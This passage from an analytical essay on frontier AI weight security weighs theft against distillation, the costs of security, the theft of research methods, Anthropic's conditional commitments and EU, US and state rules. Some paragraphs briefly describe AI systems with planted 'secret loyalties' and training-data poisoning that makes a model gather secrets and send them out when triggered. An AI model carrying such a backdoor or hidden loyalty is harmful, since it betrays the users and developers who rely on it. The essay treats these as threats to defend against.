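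The distinction also matters when people use the advisory to argue for SL5. The advisory is strong evidence that Chinese companies want what American models can do, but weaker evidence that someone is about to steal the weights, because a company that can get much of what it wants by asking the models questions has less need to risk theft. That need could grow, as Anthropic expects, if developers make distillation harder.

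### When rivals are only months behind

Chinese developers openly release the weights of many of their models, and researchers told CBS News that this was narrowing China's gap with the United States. If anyone will soon be able to download a comparable model, a developer may have less reason to slow its research to protect its own.

A simple calculation shows how much the gap matters. Suppose strict security slows research by a fraction *s*, and a theft would cost the developer a lead of *m* months. A year of strict security then costs 12*s* months of progress. If it would prevent any theft during that year, it pays for itself when the chance of a theft without it is at least

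**p = 12s / m**

| Slowdown from security | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 per cent | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 30 per cent | Never pays | 60% | 30% |

For example, a 10 per cent slowdown means losing 1.2 months of progress a year. With a six-month lead, the security is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 20 per cent, and with a three-month lead, if it is above 40 per cent. If the security only halves the chance of theft, these minimums double to 40 and 80 per cent. So the argument from fast-following rivals is right about commercial advantage, because a company with a smaller lead should sacrifice less to protect it.

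But the calculation covers only the developer's lead, not what the thief might do with the model. In the interview, Nevo was asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a newer model appears. He replied that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might give the attacker years of advantage. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

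This answers the objection that the victim will soon move ahead, but not the objection that others will catch up. If an open model with the same dangerous ability comes out four months after the theft, criminals can download it, so good security would have delayed them by only four months. RAND makes a similar point about publication, saying that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once anyone can get it.

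A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even imperfect security can force a state to spend more, take more risks and wait longer, and that a developer with very powerful systems could do a lot in that time. A government warned of a dangerous ability could also use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before criminals have a model that can find the flaws.

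Delaying a theft matters most when the model can speed up AI research. Suppose a rival is three months behind and steals a model that doubles its pace. It gains three months immediately. Over the next three months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at its old pace, a gain of three more. The theft has then put it six months ahead of where it would have been, twice the original gap. This assumes that the rival has enough chips for the extra experiments, and a Chinese company might not.

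Unreleased models are another exception. Rivals can distill only models they can query, and nobody outside a company can query its most capable internal models. Theft may be the only quick way to get one, so the gap between public models probably understates what a thief could gain.

Tampering remains just as dangerous when rivals catch up, even if their models are open, because an attacker who corrupts a developer's model can still harm everyone who relies on it. Tom Davidson, also in the 80,000 Hours collection, warns of AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would serve someone other than the people using them. If a model does much of a company's research, a hidden loyalty could be worse than a stolen copy, because the model might help to build its successors.

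### What weight security leaves exposed

Someone who wants to build frontier models may not need to steal weights if they can steal training techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A spy who stole this technique before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward.

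Even limiting outbound data to half a megabit per second would not stop this kind of theft. A one-page description of a training method is about three kilobytes and would pass through in a twentieth of a second. Keeping weights only on servers doesn't help either, because researchers' code and notes are on their laptops.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal research methods. Most also apply to model weights, but six were new, including recruiting former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation and reading screens over their shoulders. The experts considered spying through people the biggest threat. They thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses on the list, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

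The framework has five levels, matched to the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, and then adds measures for its methods. Level 1 adds little. The costs rise quickly after level 2:

| Level for research methods | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
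| 3 | Formal groups with separate access; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Travel rules; reporting of personal relationships; review of publications; no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere | Likely to change how the whole company operates |
| 5 | No remote work; no staff shared between the most sensitive groups; living quarters on site | Severe limits on flexibility |

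Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at levels 4 and 5 to conflict with productivity more sharply for methods than for weights, because protecting methods means restricting who knows what. Research often advances when someone combines ideas from different projects, and level 5 would largely forbid that for the most sensitive work.

Timing is also difficult because some methods stay valuable for years, while others lose their advantage within weeks as rivals discover them independently. A secure building that takes three years to finish will not protect this year's methods, so a company that builds one is betting that its future discoveries will be worth hiding.

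Developers' AI tools can also leak methods. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal one group's work to another. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data so that the model collects secrets and sends them out when triggered. Security staff at frontier developers told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that both risks were a growing concern. A company that gives its models more research work therefore has to limit what they can read, as it does with employees.

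The experts in the 2026 study disagreed more about whether strict security was worth the cost than about the cost itself. Those who wanted strict security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted the need for security. Their views on physical protection depended partly on their careers. Those from intelligence work mostly considered soundproofing and radio shielding essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money.

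## Whether a developer can keep to either timetable alone

A developer that hardens its security early, or pauses until its security is ready, may have competitors that do neither. Suppose two companies are level and strict security would slow either of them by 10 per cent. If both adopt it, each loses 1.2 months of progress a year but they stay level. If only one does, it falls another 1.2 months behind every year. With a 30 per cent slowdown, a company that adopted strict security alone would lose a three-month lead in ten months. Both companies might prefer everyone to have strict security, but neither wants to adopt it first.

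Thresholds and dates share a collective-action problem. Under either rule, a company that isn't ready in time has to stop or break its promise, and stopping is most expensive when nobody else stops. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that developers may even have a reason to underinvest in security if they believe their peers are doing so.

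The problem is milder for theft than for most dangers from AI, because a company that prevents a theft keeps its own lead. But the public's safety depends on every company with a comparable model. If three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 49 per cent. If one company makes theft impossible, the figure falls only to 36 per cent. If all three halve their own risk, it falls to 27 per cent. A thief who finds one company too well defended can try the next, so one company's effort probably helps the public even less than in this example.

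The argument that a developer cannot act alone is strongest for measures that cause long delays. A 17-month pause could leave a company too far behind its rivals to compete, but a measure that slows research by 1 per cent sets it back less than four days a year. A company can also move old copies of its models into offline storage without its rivals' agreement.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

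In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has always allowed itself some exceptions to its policy. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version of the policy set a much lower bar for doing so. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did, it promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

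Since February 2026, Anthropic has had three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern models past its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will at least match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
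- If any competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises to delay leave out what may be the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic has two close rivals, one with excellent security and one without. The second rival alone releases Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead of it and not all competitors are safe.

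Critics can fairly reply that such promises let every company wait for the others. If OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's wording, each would need strong evidence of its rivals' security before it had to match them, and none would have to upgrade first. That evidence is hard to get because companies keep their security details secret. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It recommends roughly SL4 at this threshold. If the reviews reported in December are right, OpenAI is at SL3 or below, so the second promise would probably not apply today.

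The third promise avoids the deadlock because a single competitor can trigger it. It could work well for security if companies privately told each other what they had built and what it cost, since they are unlikely to publish enough for a rival to judge.

Anthropic also has to follow a stricter procedure when it justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals. It can still make that argument, but it must do so openly. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report must also compare its protections with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

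Williams and Freund accept the collective-action problem but argue that a company which believes in it should campaign harder for regulation. In early 2026, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

### What governments require

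A government can remove the disadvantage of going first by requiring the same security of every company. The main rules in force or agreed by December 2026 do little of this.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it cover theft of weights? | Who chooses the level of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | New models since August 2025; protection may increase with capability | Yes | The company, subject to the EU's judgment of what is adequate |
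| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, for unreleased models | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, in similar terms | The company |
| White House Accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Not among its listed controls | The company |

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. New models in the group have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies,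 according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website.

Companies can show that they comply by following the Code or in another way. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for each company to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. In choosing them, the company must consider its models' current and expected abilities. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes the specific measures for protecting unreleased weights, including encryption and limits on physical access.

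The Code lets companies introduce these measures in stages as their models become more capable, so it works mainly like a capability threshold. But it doesn't specify the thresholds, a RAND level or a date for state-level protection. On paper, a company that doesn't expect states to attack it could leave out protection against them.

The main advantage of the EU's approach over voluntary policies is that the AI Office can see a company's reasoning. By the time a company releases a model, it must give the office a report that explains which attackers it can stop and how its measures compare with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The company can redact its report only where national security law requires it. The report must also describe how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months and any new protections it plans, but the slowest measures take longer than that.

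The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, but less so for tampering.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law therefore makes a company's own policy legally binding, whether it uses thresholds or dates, but sets no minimum level of security.

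A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so missing a goal on its voluntary roadmap would probably not in itself break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest.

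SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the company might not have to report the theft under this rule. The EU's Code is stricter and calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

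New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's SB 53. The act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Like SB 53, it affects the security of model weights mainly by making companies explain their plans and keep to them.

A June 2026 US executive order uses a capability threshold that the federal government sets itself. Agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and to decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the NSA's director makes the final decision, and calls the order a voluntary framework. This kind of threshold takes the decision away from the company that would have to pay for the upgrade, but the public can't check a classified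 test.

The White House Accord uses fixed dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have internal and external auditors check that the controls work, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

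In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have board committees review compliance by the same day. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

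The Accord's controls are meant to stop models from helping with attacks or breaking into other systems by themselves. They do not cover theft of the weights, so a company could meet every deadline and remain at SL3. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three cloud companies that hold copies of Anthropic's weights, are not among the six signatories. The Accord commits the signatories to meet regularly and agree on standards, so they could still use it to protect the weights by adding a common security level and asking the auditors to check it.

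The EU and California both use training compute to decide which companies to cover. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so a compute threshold gives earlier warning than a test of the finished model. But the threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about an eighth of that two years later, and the new model would fall below the EU's threshold.

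### RAND's options for the United States

Mitch and colleagues looked at how US authorities enforce security in other fields, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that an effective system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and consequences for companies that fail. They then described four options:

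| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress creates a regulator that can inspect, fine and suspend developers of high-risk models | High; aims to stop states | High |
| Approval for federal use | The government buys AI only from developers that pass a security assessment | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body audits its members and can publicly withdraw certification | Medium to low | Low |
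| Voluntary cooperation | The government shares intelligence, expertise and staff vetting | Low | Low |

Only the first option fully addresses the collective-action problem, because it covers every high-risk developer, willing or not. Under the second, a company that finds the rules too expensive can give up its government customers. Under the third, an industry body that sets strict standards may lose the members it most needs.

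Mandatory standards would also take the longest to introduce. Congress would have to pass a law, and the new regulator would have to hire staff and write detailed rules, before companies knew exactly what to build. Voluntary cooperation could start sooner and help with some of the slow work, such as vetting staff, which was also part of Nevo's proposed national programme. The government could begin with cooperation while it prepared a law, although companies might then argue that the law was no longer needed.

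Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and help foreign competitors, such as those in China. A US law would stop American companies from undercutting each other, but the country would face the same choice Anthropic faces now. Foreign competition is a stronger objection to rules that slow research than to rules against theft, because theft is one way for a foreign competitor to catch up.

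### Whether organisations meet imposed deadlines

Governments have set security deadlines for their own agencies, and the results so far are mixed.

| US programme | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced security logs at civilian agencies | August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies met it |
| Zero-trust goals at civilian agencies | 30 September 2024 | The 24 largest agencies reported completing more than 90 per cent |
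| Zero trust at the Pentagon | 30 September 2027 | Not yet due; one Navy system had completed 151 of 152 activities by 2024 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | 2030 and 2035 | Not yet due |

A zero-trust network checks every user and device each time they request something, even if they are already inside the network. In January 2022 the White House budget office gave civilian agencies until the end of fiscal 2024 to meet zero-trust goals such as logins that resist phishing and encrypted internal traffic. Shortly before the deadline, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, said the largest agencies had completed more than 90 per cent of the work.

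That is a good result for a programme of less than three years, and it suggests that a date can make large organisations act. But the agencies reported their own progress, and a percentage doesn't show whether they had left the hardest tasks until last. Anthropic could likewise meet its goal of completing a "strong majority" of its security improvements with the hardest ones unfinished.

The results for logging were much worse. In August 2021 the budget office told agencies to keep detailed records of activity on their systems, which investigators need to trace a break-in. Agencies had two years to reach the most advanced level of logging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that three of the 23 agencies it examined had reached that level. Three more had reached the basic level, and the other 17 had not reached even that. Agencies blamed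 staff shortages and technical difficulties, among other things. Their failure is a discouraging precedent for SL5, because they could have met the deadline without inventing anything new.

The Pentagon's November 2022 strategy gave the whole department almost five years, until the end of fiscal 2027, to reach a "target level" made up of 91 of the 152 activities it lists. Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for office work, had completed all 91 and 60 of the other 61 by 2024. But a modern cloud service is much easier to secure than a department full of old systems, so Flank Speed's success is weak evidence that the Pentagon as a whole will be on time. An AI developer would have a similar advantage if it built a secure site from scratch instead of converting its existing one.

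All these agencies answer to the government that set the deadlines, and none risked losing customers to a rival by complying. An AI company would have more reason to delay, but it can hire and buy equipment faster than a government department.

### When a discovery overtakes the date

The move to quantum-resistant encryption has the longest timetable of the four. In 2022 President Biden set the goal of removing as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. A 2024 draft plan from NIST would discourage widely used forms of vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban them after 2035. The White House estimated that the change would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

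An earlier change of this kind took longer than planned. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that helps to prove a file is genuine. NIST told agencies to stop using it for new digital signatures after 2010, then allowed them to continue until the end of 2013. A deadline puts less pressure on people to finish if it moves back when the work is late.

The Record reported in December 2026 that unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch away from it. But on 3 December, members of the White House AI task force and the six Accord companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

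The 2030 and 2035 dates were forecasts of how long the old encryption would remain safe enough. The discoveries gave officials reason to act sooner, but replacing the encryption still takes as long. In Mosca's terms, z may have shrunk while y stayed the same. An agency that has already found all its vulnerable systems and begun replacing them can assign more people to the work, but one that had planned to begin in 2030 first has to find out what it needs to replace.

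A separate discovery also raised questions about the replacement encryption. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the main new US encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break those standards and advised organisations to continue the switch, but it expected the attack to improve. An organisation that switches early therefore needs systems that let it change the encryption again without rebuilding everything.

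AI developers could treat the date for a security upgrade as the latest acceptable one and review it whenever new evidence arrives. Someone other than the developer should be able to bring the date forward, because a company that is already behind has little reason to do so itself.
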